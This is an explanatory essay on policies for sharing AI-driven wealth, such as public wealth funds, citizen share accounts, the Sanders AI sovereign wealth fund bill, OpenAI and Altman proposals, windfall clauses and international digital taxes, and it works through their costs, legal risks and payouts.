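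Huang and Manning suggest that these models could let workers keep a stake in their companies as AI reduces the need for labour. That depends on what happens to the shares of people who leave. For example, a private company with 1,000 workers might have $100 million of shares in its plan, or $100,000 each. If AI lets it run with 100 workers, the plan would normally buy the other 900 workers' shares at a price set before most of the gains from automation. The remaining 100 would then own the whole company and receive all the later profits. To spread those profits, the plan would have to let displaced workers keep their shares.

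Employee ownership does nothing for people who never worked at the company, including graduates whom companies have stopped hiring, and little for staff at companies that AI puts out of business. It also concentrates risk, because a worker can lose a job and savings in the same bankruptcy. This happened at United Airlines, which went bankrupt in 2002, eight years after employees took a majority stake in exchange for lower pay. Australia's compulsory retirement accounts avoid that problem by investing across many companies. They hold nearly $4.2 trillion, more than the country's GDP, according to Berggruen and Gardels. But contributions are linked to pay, so they would stop for anyone who stopped working.

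### Choices in designing a fund or account

Dynan and colleagues list the main decisions a government would face, including how to pay for the assets. A government could borrow to buy shares, as Japan's has in effect done for decades, and keep the difference between the return on the shares and the interest on the debt. If the United States borrowed $1 trillion at 2% interest and earned 5% on the shares, both after inflation, it would gain $30 billion a year, or about $88 per American. If share prices then fell by 40%, it would still owe $1 trillion. Budget forecasts could hide this risk by counting the expected return as certain.

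Using taxes avoids the debt, but people would be paying for a fund whose benefits come mostly after they have retired or died. If AI were already displacing workers, taxpayers would have to support them and build the fund at the same time. Dynan and colleagues also discuss having companies pay the tax in their own shares, which is the basis of several proposals for AI companies.

A fund that buys only listed shares would miss gains that companies make before going public. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Dynan and colleagues, estimate that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Buying into young private companies could capture more of AI's gains, but some of those companies would fail in public view, and officials would face pressure to favour well-connected founders.

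The government must also decide whether to vote its shares. An active fund could press companies to retrain staff before dismissing them, but politicians could also use it to reward allies. Dynan and colleagues warn that the safeguards around a passive fund might weaken over time. But if a very large fund owned 60% of a company and abstained, an investor with just over 20% would control most of the votes cast. A $128 trillion fund would be worth more than all the companies on the American stock market combined, so it would face this problem almost everywhere. It could limit the problem by letting citizens direct the votes attached to their share of the fund.

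With individual accounts, the most important decision is whether people can sell. Dynan and colleagues describe two extremes. At one, each person gets claims on a public fund at birth or adulthood and can't sell them or borrow against them. At the other, each 18-year-old gets shares in an index fund and can sell them at any time, perhaps with a penalty. Locked claims protect people from bad decisions and fraud, but they might not feel like property. Sellable shares let someone pay for training or move to a city with more jobs, but people in trouble may sell at the worst time. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, many poor households sold them for very little, and a small group of buyers gained control of much of the country's industry. A compromise would let people cash in part of their claims after specific events, such as losing a job.

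Locked accounts also need a rule for how people get the money. Dynan and colleagues' locked version would require people to convert their claims into an annuity, a regular income for life, at a set age. An annuity can pay more than a fund that preserves its capital because it spends the capital and uses money from people who die early to support those who live longer. The $18,700 account would pay about $750 a year under the 4% rule. An annuity could pay about $1,070 if the provider earned 3% after inflation and people lived another 25 years on average. But it would leave nothing for their children, who would need new deposits of their own.

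## Proposals to give citizens shares in AI companies

A government would need decades to save enough tax revenue for a fund that could replace wages. It could move faster by taking shares from the companies that expect to profit from AI. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed taking a 50% stake in every large AI company. OpenAI, the Trump administration, and politicians in California and Britain have suggested smaller or vaguer versions. An older idea relies on promises from the companies themselves.

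### The Sanders bill

Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. Its definition of AI business covers data centres, the chips and other equipment inside them, robots that use AI, and models trained with at least 10^25 calculations. The Treasury would adjust the 10^25 threshold every year. Whether a company is taxed depends on its sales, so companies that make no profit would also have to pay.

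Besides the famous AI developers, this definition covers a manufacturer of network switches for AI data centres, and probably a landlord who rents out large liquid-cooled halls for servers. An insurer that replaces its claims clerks with AI would pay nothing, because it neither makes nor sells the model. Owners might also limit a company's growth to stay below the sales threshold. If a robot maker worth $2 billion raised its sales from $199 million to $201 million, its owners would lose $1 billion. A tax that rose gradually with sales would avoid this.

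Companies would pay in newly issued shares. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund, so the existing owners would keep their shares but own only half of the company. The fund would receive shares of every class in proportion, so if a founder controls a company through shares with extra votes, the fund would get as many of those shares as already exist.

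The bill also taxes shares that a company issues later, including shares for staff, although Sanders calls the tax "one-time". If a company worth $200 billion has already paid the tax and then raises $10 billion, new investors get shares worth $10 billion and the fund gets the same number for free. The company is now worth $210 billion, so the older shares, half of which belong to the fund, must be worth $190 billion. The original private owners have lost $5 billion, and the fund has gained $5 billion. AI companies raise a lot of money, and this is in effect a 50% tax on doing so.

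Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate their AI business. After that, the two could have no shared directors, joint ventures or cross-ownership. Google would have to split its models and data centres from its search engine, which depends on them. Large corporate separations often take a year or more.

Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would pick them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, subject to Senate approval, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and place directors on each company's board to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. Those directors could put these goals ahead of profit, and shareholders couldn't sue them for doing so.

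Half of the votes is enough to block a decision but not to pass one. But the fund would gain a majority if a company bought back shares from its other owners. If a company with 200 shares bought back 10 of them, the fund would hold 100 of the remaining 190, or 53%.

### What the bill would pay

Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would be worth $7 trillion, and a 5% payout would give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his office. (The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) wrongly describes the yearly payment as monthly.) The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,024 for each of 341.8 million residents. This is about 7% of a $15,000 basic income.

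But the bill doesn't guarantee the payment. It allows Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year on direct payments or on services such as health care and housing, so legislators would have to decide every year how to divide the money, as they do in Alaska. Payouts also can't require the fund to sell shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends. To give the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private owners would hold the other half of the shares.

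That isn't plausible soon. Some of the most valuable AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, weren't profitable when Sanders introduced the bill, as Munis (2026) notes in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*. Large technology companies that pay dividends often pay less than 1% of their value a year. The table shows the yearly payment per person at different dividend rates, and how it would change if share prices halved.

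| Dividends as a share of company value | Fund worth $7 trillion | Fund worth $3.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,024 | $512 |
| 1% | $205 | $102 |
| 0.5% | $102 | $51 |

The bill itself could lower share prices, because investors would pay less for a company whose directors may put other goals ahead of profit. A fall would also quickly reduce people's payouts, because these depend on the fund's average value over one year, while Alaska uses a five-year average.

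Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would owe nothing, since it wouldn't have paid for the shares. But households and public services that had come to rely on money from the shares would still lose it.

Sanders wants control of AI at least as much as he wants the money. He told reporters that the commissioners could work to stop decisions that might lead to widespread job loss. The bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it, and Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so he would have to reintroduce it. President Trump could also veto it.

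### OpenAI's fund and Altman's ideas

Most of the other proposals leave much more undecided.

| Proposal | Where the assets come from | Who controls them | What people get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | New shares equal to half of each company | Seven commissioners | Up to 5% of the fund a year, if Congress agrees | Lapses in January 2027 |
| OpenAI's fund | Not specified; later, 5% of each developer | A public fund | Possibly direct payments | In talks with the White House in July 2026 |
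| Altman's yearly levy | 2.5% of large companies' value, in shares | A public fund | Shares or payments | An idea from 2021 |
| Universal basic compute | AI companies' computing capacity | The companies | Computing time to use or sell | An idea from 2024 |
| Trump's public stake | Voluntary transfers | Undecided | Undecided | Under discussion in July 2026 |
| Newsom's equity fund | Not specified | Not specified | Partly support for displaced workers | A governor's proposal |
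| Byrne's dividend fund | Stakes in return for public help | A permanent public fund | A share of the gains | One MP's proposal |
| Windfall clause | A company's promise of future profits | Whoever the contract names | Depends on the contract | No leading AI company is known to have signed one |

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a fund that would give every citizen a stake and invest in both AI companies and the firms that adopt AI. The main passage, quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide how to fill the fund. If the companies gave shares, their owners would pay, but if the government bought the shares with tax money, taxpayers would pay and AI companies would gain a very large new investor. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

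By July, Altman had suggested a 5% stake, according to Tom's Hardware. He wanted other developers to give the same, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would. At OpenAI's valuation of $850 billion (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*), a 5% stake is worth $42.5 billion, or $124 per American. If it paid out 5% of its value annually, each person would get about $6 a year.

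OpenAI could gain much more from giving the government a 5% stake than the stake would cost it. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that the talks took place while the White House was deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. A 5% stake would also cost OpenAI far less than the 50% that Sanders wants, which Altman told him he couldn't support. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman had been privately pitching a government stake to officials before Sanders went public, so the offer wasn't just a response to him.

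Altman was once best known in this debate for supporting cash payments, but he later put more emphasis on assets. In 2021 he proposed that companies above a certain size give a public fund 2.5% of their market value in shares each year. If the companies covered by the Sanders bill are worth $14 trillion together, the fund would receive $350 billion of shares in the first year. If it kept all its shares, it would own half of each company after about 27 years. Investors would have much more time to adjust than under the Sanders bill, but the public would own very little at first.

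In a 2024 podcast interview, Altman wondered whether "universal basic compute" might suit the future better than a basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing capacity behind a future AI model, which they could use, sell or donate. The best argument for this comes from economic models like Restrepo's, in which nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power. But people would get only a yearly allowance of computing time. The company would still own the computers and decide what people could do with the model.

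Most displaced workers would have to sell their computing allowance to pay rent, so its price would matter. If everyone received a fixed amount of computing worth $1,000 and the price of computing halved every year, the allowance would be worth $125 after three years. A fixed percentage of all computing would hold its value better, because the total would grow as the price fell. If the government bought the computing time for people, AI companies would gain a very large, guaranteed customer.

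### Trump, Newsom and Byrne

President Trump has talked about making the American public a partner in AI companies. He prefers voluntary stakes to a compulsory tax, but has said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on some of the economics, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). His officials disagree on what to do with the shares. Munis reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into Trump Accounts. Those accounts are for children, so adults who lose their jobs would get nothing from Bessent's version. Anthropic has proposed capital accounts that would give priority to people in jobs exposed to AI, which would address job losses better.

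The administration's model is its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which had roughly quadrupled in value by June, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. One good investment doesn't show that officials can pick companies well, and a stake gives Trump leverage over a company as well as a return. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a formal fund, but creating one would require a law. A president can't do it by executive order, as Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute says in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

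Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, called in June for a "national public equity fund" that would take a major stake in the AI economy. In *It's time for a national billionaires’ tax and a new social compact*, he suggests spending part of the fund on people such as a laid-off factory worker or a young programmer who can't find a job. He doesn't say how large the stake would be or how the fund would get it. Newsom leaves office in January 2027 and is considering a run for president. Cooper (2026) observes in *Newsom calls for a national billionaires’ tax* that the plan aligns him with his party's populist left.

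Liam Byrne, a British Labour MP, proposes a more practical way to obtain the shares. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helps a company create value. His clearest example is electricity, because British data centres have to wait years for a grid connection, and Microsoft has been offered dates as late as 2033.

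Suppose a data centre costs £1 billion to build and would earn £100 million a year. If the government connected it to the grid four years early in return for a 10% stake, the owner would give up about £100 million of value and gain up to £400 million of earnings, less the cost of paying for construction sooner. The owner would benefit, although another project might have to wait longer. But a 10% stake in a hundred such data centres would be worth only £10 billion, or about £145 for each person in Britain.

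Byrne wants Britain to build data centres and adopt AI faster, and he thinks voters will resist unless they get a share of the gains. He cites a survey by King's College London in which only 7% of the public expected the benefits to be shared fairly. The fund isn't government policy.

### The windfall clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed the windfall clause in 2020. A company would sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large, for example more than 1% of everything the world produces in a year. That threshold is now about $1.2 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned in a year. If a company made $2.2 trillion and had promised 20% of its profits above the threshold, it would pay out $200 billion. That is about $24 for each person in the world, or $585 for each American if only Americans received it.

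A promise to share very large future profits costs a company almost nothing today, because it will probably never have to pay, but it might win the company goodwill and help it recruit. It is hard to make such a promise last. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised anything above that to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, although the nonprofit kept about a quarter of the new company. A binding contract would be harder to abandon, but its beneficiaries would need the right to enforce it.

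### Investment and relocation

Critics of the Sanders bill expect it to slow innovation and drive companies abroad. Nobody knows how large these effects would be, because no country has taken half of an industry this way in comparable conditions. But the bill's tax on later share issues makes the criticism about innovation persuasive. Companies could avoid some of that tax by borrowing, since the bill doesn't count bonds as shares, but more debt would make them more likely to go bankrupt.

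Exempting new shares that a company sells at a fair price would remove much of this problem, but Sanders would have to accept less control for the fund in return for more investment. If the $200 billion company raised $10 billion this way, the fund's shares would still be worth $100 billion. Its stake would fall from 50% to about 48%, however, so it could no longer block decisions alone.

The bill does more to stop existing companies from leaving than to stop founders from starting new ones abroad. It would treat a company that moves abroad as American if its old shareholders still held most of it, or if its managers stayed and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income remained in the United States. This rule exempts companies with substantial business in the new country.

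### Legal challenges

The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, other than an income tax, among the states by population. Taxes on owning property have usually counted as direct taxes, and a tax of half a company's shares resembles a tax on owning property. The bill calls the tax an excise, meaning a tax on an activity, which might help the tax survive a court challenge. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court did not decide whether Congress can tax people's holdings.

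The government also can't take private property without paying for it. Courts rarely treat taxes as takings, but in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed compensation to raisin growers it had told to hand over part of their crop. AI companies would probably argue that the same rule applies to shares. If they won, the fund would cost $7 trillion, or about 1.3 years of federal revenue.

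DeHaven's related moral objection is that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources they already owned or controlled, whereas AI companies are private. Sanders replies that AI is a public resource because companies trained it on humanity's books, art, code and conversations. This is a reasonable argument for a public share in companies that train models, but a weaker one for taking half of a company that makes chips or network switches. It would also give people outside the United States a claim. Byrne's approach avoids most of these problems because companies would agree to give up shares in exchange for something the state controls.

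The commission could also face a legal challenge. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court has been narrowing this kind of protection. If the Court struck it down here, a president could replace commissioners at will and direct half of the votes in every large American AI company.

### A government that regulates the companies it owns

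The government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them, so DeHaven doubts that it could be a neutral owner. Owning shares would also increase its financial interest in their profits. It already takes 21% of a company's profits in corporate tax, and if it owned half of the shares, it would also have a claim on half of the remaining 79%, for a total of about 60%. If safety tests then delayed a model and reduced the company's profit by $10 billion, the public would lose about $6 billion instead of $2.1 billion.

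To counter this, the bill directs the commissioners to promote safety and keeps them separate from regulators. But Congress also regulates AI, and voters who received a cheque every year might punish legislators who reduced it. Alaska's politicians already face this pressure. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that a state owner would have strong reasons never to let the companies fail. The bill bans bailouts from the fund, but Congress could still pay for one with other money.

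Owning half of every competitor could also weaken competition. If one AI developer cut its prices to win customers from another, the fund would gain on one holding and lose on the other. The bill bars the commission from coordinating rivals, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all of the fund's directors must pursue the same goals. A fund without voting rights would avoid many of these conflicts, but it would lack the power to stop harmful decisions, which is much of what Sanders wants.

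### Whether AI companies will keep the gains

A fund that holds only AI companies would be much riskier than a widely spread one like Norway's. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell 78% between 2000 and 2002 and took about 15 years to recover. A similar fall would cut Sanders's $1,024 payment to about $225.

The risk might be worth taking if AI companies did best when workers did worst, because the fund would then work like insurance. But the gains from automation could go mainly to the firms that use AI. In the earlier example, AI does a $50,000 job for $15,000. If the AI company keeps 30% of the $15,000 as profit, it makes $4,500, and the fund's half is $2,250. The employer saves $35,000, none of which goes to the fund.

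The Sanders fund would earn far more if a few developers dominated the market. If they could charge $45,000 for the same work at the same cost, their profit would be $34,500 and the fund's half would be $17,250. The fund would therefore pay most when competition was weakest, although the bill requires its commissioners to promote fair competition.

OpenAI's fund would partly solve this by also investing in firms that adopt AI, and Altman's levy would apply to every large company, not just AI companies. Both would collect part of the employer's $35,000 for as long as the employer kept it as profit. If competition forced the employer to cut prices, the money would go to its customers. People who had lost their jobs would benefit from the lower prices only in proportion to what they could still afford to buy.

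## Payments compared with ownership: risk, control, permanence and reach across borders

A government can claim a fifth of a company's profits by taxing them at 20%, without owning any of the company. The economist Dean Baker (2017) proposed that companies give the government non-voting shares instead of paying corporate tax. A company with 100 shares would issue 25 more, so the government would hold 20% of the total. The government would receive the same dividend per share as other shareholders, and would sell the same proportion of its shares whenever the company bought some back.

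If the company makes $50 million and pays it all out, the government gets $10 million under either arrangement. In other situations the two can differ:

| What happens to a company making $50 million | Cash from a 20% tax | Cash from a 20% non-voting stake |
|---|---|---|
| It pays out all its profit | $10 million | $10 million |
| It books half its profit in a country with no corporate tax | $5 million | $10 million |
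| It keeps $30 million to invest | $10 million | $4 million, plus a fifth of what the company keeps |
| Its profit halves | $5 million | $5 million |
| Congress halves the tax rate | $5 million | $10 million |

Companies avoid tax to pay their shareholders more. A government that held shares would gain from this, and Baker argues that managers could cheat it only by cheating the other owners too. The protection is weaker if a founder controls the company, because the founder could take money out as a huge salary or sell the company's software cheaply to another business they own. Baker would also let companies choose between giving the government shares and paying the tax. Tax inspectors could then concentrate on companies that chose the tax, since they presumably expect to pay less than the official rate.

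A fall in profits costs the government the same under a basic income as under shared ownership, but who bears the loss depends on what the government has promised. If everyone in the United States receives $1,000 a year, and profits and share prices both fall permanently by 40%, a fund that pays out a share of its value would eventually cut the payment to $600. People with individual accounts would lose as much. A basic income fixed by law would stay at $1,000, and the government would have to raise about $137 billion a year from other taxes or borrowing. Taxpayers as a group can usually bear that loss better than a household without wages can.

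Neither the tax nor Baker's shares give the government a vote. If the shares replace the tax, the government gains no more from the company's profits than it did before, so it has no new reason to regulate the company gently. The conflict between profiting from a company and regulating it becomes serious when the government's stake is large, carries votes and is added to the tax, as in the Sanders bill.

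Taxes are easier to repeal than public ownership stakes. Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in 2017 with a narrow majority. To cut a 35% public stake by the same amount, it would have had to give private owners 14% of every company, and Dynan and colleagues expect that this would face greater political and legal obstacles. They add that people may see dividends as income they have earned. But protecting the assets doesn't guarantee the payments. Alaska's legislators have paid much smaller dividends than the old formula would give, though the state still has its fund.

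### Control over capital

Trammell and Ho order the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces the income. From least to most:

| Scheme | What citizens control |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing, since owners give only if they choose to |
| Basic income | Their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Public wealth fund | The same, but the state also acts as a shareholder and receives dividends wherever the company moves |
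| Universal basic capital | Their own dividends and shareholder votes, without the state in between |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Particular machines, which each owner can direct, shut down or destroy |

The order has exceptions. A public fund that casts 20% of the votes in a company might influence it more than 100 million people who each own a few shares and never vote them.

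### Would the payments last?

The main argument for giving people more control is that they may lose political power once nobody needs their labour. Democracy and the welfare state spread after the Industrial Revolution, when employers needed large numbers of skilled workers. Those workers could read, lived close together in cities and could stop production by striking. If robots do all the work, strikes will no longer stop production. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that a government with a robotic army could also suppress a revolt without any popular support. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he worries about people depending on a cheque, because whoever held office would then control whether their basic needs were met.

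Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Every rich country already makes large payments to people whose labour employers don't value much, including pensioners, disabled people and the very poor. Rich taxpayers keep funding these payments partly because other rich taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes anyone who cheats. That arrangement could in principle continue indefinitely.

Pensioners are an imperfect precedent. They are a minority, most of them used to work, and today's workers expect to retire. After full automation, a small group of owners might be supporting almost everyone else without ever expecting to need the payments themselves. But pensioners protect their benefits mainly by voting, and people without jobs would also have votes and would be the majority. The precedent is therefore reassuring as long as elections still decide who governs, which the pessimists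 doubt.

Trammell and Patel say redistribution could even become easier, because governments would no longer need to encourage hard work by letting people keep most of what they earn, and because voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They also suggest that people who can't stop production might still have power because they could cause destruction, for example with engineered viruses. Relying on this seems unsafe, since a threat strong enough to force concessions from the rich could also kill many people by accident.

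Patel asked Imas whether every kind of government redistribution would leave people at the mercy of whoever held office. Imas replied that universal basic capital would give people property rights. But property rights also depend on the state, because courts enforce them, and a government that no longer feared its voters could cancel people's shares or tax their dividends at 100%. Ownership probably gives some extra protection if citizens hold the same shares as rich investors, because seizing them would alarm the other shareholders, whereas a special class of citizens' shares would be easier to abolish.

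Kill switches would make owners less dependent on courts by letting them shut down their machines themselves. But one angry owner, or a hacker, could also shut down part of a power station. Trammell and Ho acknowledge the immense risks and use the idea mainly to show how far owners' control could extend.

Equal ownership may not stay equal. Suppose two people each receive $400,000 of shares that return 10% a year. One spends the full 10% each year, while the other spends 4% and reinvests 6%. After 30 years, the first still has $400,000 and the second has $2.3 million. Today, saving by the rich also raises demand for workers, which helps to limit the gap. Trammell and Patel expect that effect to disappear under full automation, so they favour a progressive tax on capital, heavier taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. Even after a single grant of shares, each generation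 would therefore have to win the argument over redistribution again.

### Cash or capital

Even if owning capital is safer, the state doesn't have to buy it for people. It could pay them cash and let them decide, just as it can give poor families money instead of food stamps. Some would buy shares or a family farm, while others would pay off a debt or move to another city, which might be worth much more to them. Trammell and Ho discuss three reasons for giving capital directly.

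People may save too little, perhaps because they are used to always being able to go back to work. The cash trials give this some support, since recipients in the OpenResearch study saved almost nothing. But they had low incomes and most had jobs, so saving may not have been the best use of the money. Saving out of a basic income would also be slow. Someone who saved $1,500 of a $15,000 payment every year at a 5% return would have about $50,000 after 20 years, enough to provide roughly $2,000 a year.

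Widespread ownership may also protect people other than the owner. If a few people controlled most of the machines, they could gain power over everyone, including those who had invested sensibly. Someone choosing between shares and a holiday has little reason to consider this, because their few shares make no difference. This is the strongest of the three reasons, but it applies mainly to voting shares and to a world in which capital produces most income.

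The state may also be able to invest more cheaply than individuals, particularly in private companies that small investors can't buy into. This advantage may be smaller than it seems, since most corporate capital is still in listed companies, and Trammell told Patel that he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long.

### Three kinds of disruption

If AI displaces several million people in a year and most of them find new work within two years, cash is clearly better than shares. An account with $10,000 of shares would pay about $400 a year, and its owner might have to sell during a slump. Imas likewise argues that universal basic capital can't produce useful returns within six months, whereas a negative income tax provides an income floor as soon as it takes effect. But a payment to everyone would mostly go to people who still had jobs. Longer unemployment benefits and wage insurance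 would cost far less, and the government could borrow the money and repay it as people returned to work.

Imas thinks a slow, permanent decline in jobs could be one of the worst outcomes politically, because no single year would look like an emergency. Telephone operators, for example, were displaced over two decades, and governments never responded as they did to the pandemic.

A slow decline leaves time to build assets. If the United States invested 1% of its output, about $340 billion, every year for 30 years at a 5% return, it would have around $22.6 trillion. A 4% payout would give each resident about $2,600 a year, a useful supplement. But a clerk who lost half her pay in the fifth year would still need wage insurance or a basic income.

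Neither payments nor shared ownership works if AI displaces people without producing much extra wealth, which Patel and his guests call the "messy middle". If an AI that costs $48,000 a year replaces a worker who earned $50,000, the saving is only $2,000. If the AI costs $15,000, the saving is $35,000, which could replace 70% of the lost pay. Trammell expects the range of bad outcomes to be narrow, because technology that could automate so many jobs would probably also make the economy grow quickly.

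**Rapid full automation.** If most wages disappeared within a few years, people would need cash immediately, and ownership would matter more than in the other two cases. Trammell argues that even small savings could then become large. At a 30% annual return, $10,000 would grow to about $138,000 in a decade. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or more debts than assets, according to Trammell and Patel. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in housing, which would be of little use to an economy of robots and data centres.

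Giving people shares early would help them much more than giving them the same amount later. It would also be cheaper, because investors would bid up share prices once they expected full automation, and a government that waited would pay the higher price.

Taxing capital could become harder if returns rise, because investors could shift capital abroad faster by reinvesting their profits there. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If the investor puts all new profits into the other country, it takes about eight years at a 5% return for that country to have twice as much of the capital. At a 100% return, it takes less than a year. A public fund would keep earning returns on its shares wherever the company built its next factory. The most sensible response would probably be to start cash payments at once and use part of the tax revenue to buy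 shares for citizens. Trammell suggests that the government could fund these purchases with a broad tax instead of seizing shares from the best-known companies.

### Countries without leading AI companies

Most governments can't tax the leading AI companies' profits the way the United States can. Tax treaties generally let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there. Facebook has about 65 million users in Bangladesh but no office there, according to Human Rights Watch's *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (2026). Google pays more than 80% of its corporate taxes in the United States, which provides less than half of its revenue, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*.

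Some countries tax foreign companies' local sales instead. Kenya introduced a 1.5% tax on digital services in 2021 and later replaced it with a levy of about 3%. The two raised $12 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, or about 20 cents per Kenyan. The United States has pressed other countries to withdraw similar taxes. Governments can also extend value-added tax to more digital services, as a critic of token taxes suggests in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. Local customers would pay most of that tax.

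Two international plans would give these countries more. One, negotiated through the OECD and backed by more than 140 countries, would let them tax a quarter of the largest companies' profits above 10% of revenue, divided according to where the customers are. If an AI company had $100 billion of revenue and $40 billion of profit, the countries where it sells could tax $7.5 billion of that profit. A country with 1% of its sales could tax $75 million, raising $15 million at a 20% rate. Windfall Trust suggests gradually increasing the share from a quarter to as much as half. But the plan has stalled, mainly because of American objections, and a companion minimum tax of 15% will now exempt American multinationals.

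The other plan is a United Nations tax treaty. A draft published in July would let countries tax payments for foreign digital services, though negotiators haven't settled the rates, according to EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026). If a Kenyan bank paid $2 million for a foreign AI service and the rate were 10%, Kenya would receive $200,000. Countries could adopt the treaty in 2027, but the United States has left the talks. PwC's *UN tax negotiations move from concepts to treaty text* (2026) reported that in August the remaining countries still disagreed widely about taxing rights.

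Even a successful treaty would do little for countries that lose outsourcing work. If an American bank replaced its Manila call centre with an American AI service, for example, the Philippines would have no payment to tax.

Shares don't have this limitation, because a country can own part of a company that does no business there. Trammell said countries outside the AI supply chain should both invest in a broad index of companies and retrain workers, but should give priority to investing. The countries that most need these investments would have the most trouble funding them. If a fund paid out 4% a year, Kenya would need $300 million in it to match the revenue from its digital taxes, and about $140 billion, roughly its annual GDP, to pay every Kenyan $100 a year.

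Trammell and Patel also expect full automation to end the main way poor countries have caught up, by giving their abundant workers better equipment. Foreign assets carry political risk as well. The United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022.

Some campaigners therefore want a worldwide fund. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* proposes paying for one with taxes and fees, including a 10–15% tax on AI developers' revenue above $1 billion, a tax on AI chips and a fee for training on human-made content. The campaign group expects the revenue tax alone to raise tens of billions of dollars a year at first. If it raised $50 billion a year, that would be about $6 per person worldwide.

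Paying everyone the $22.50 a month that villagers receive in the Kenyan trial would cost about $2.2 trillion a year, less than 2% of world output. AI could plausibly add that much to output, but no international body has the power to collect it. The closest precedent is the Marshall Islands, which now pays a national basic income from a wealth fund. The United States provided much of that fund's money under an agreement with the islands. A global fund would need the United States to commit far more money to countries with which it has no such agreement.
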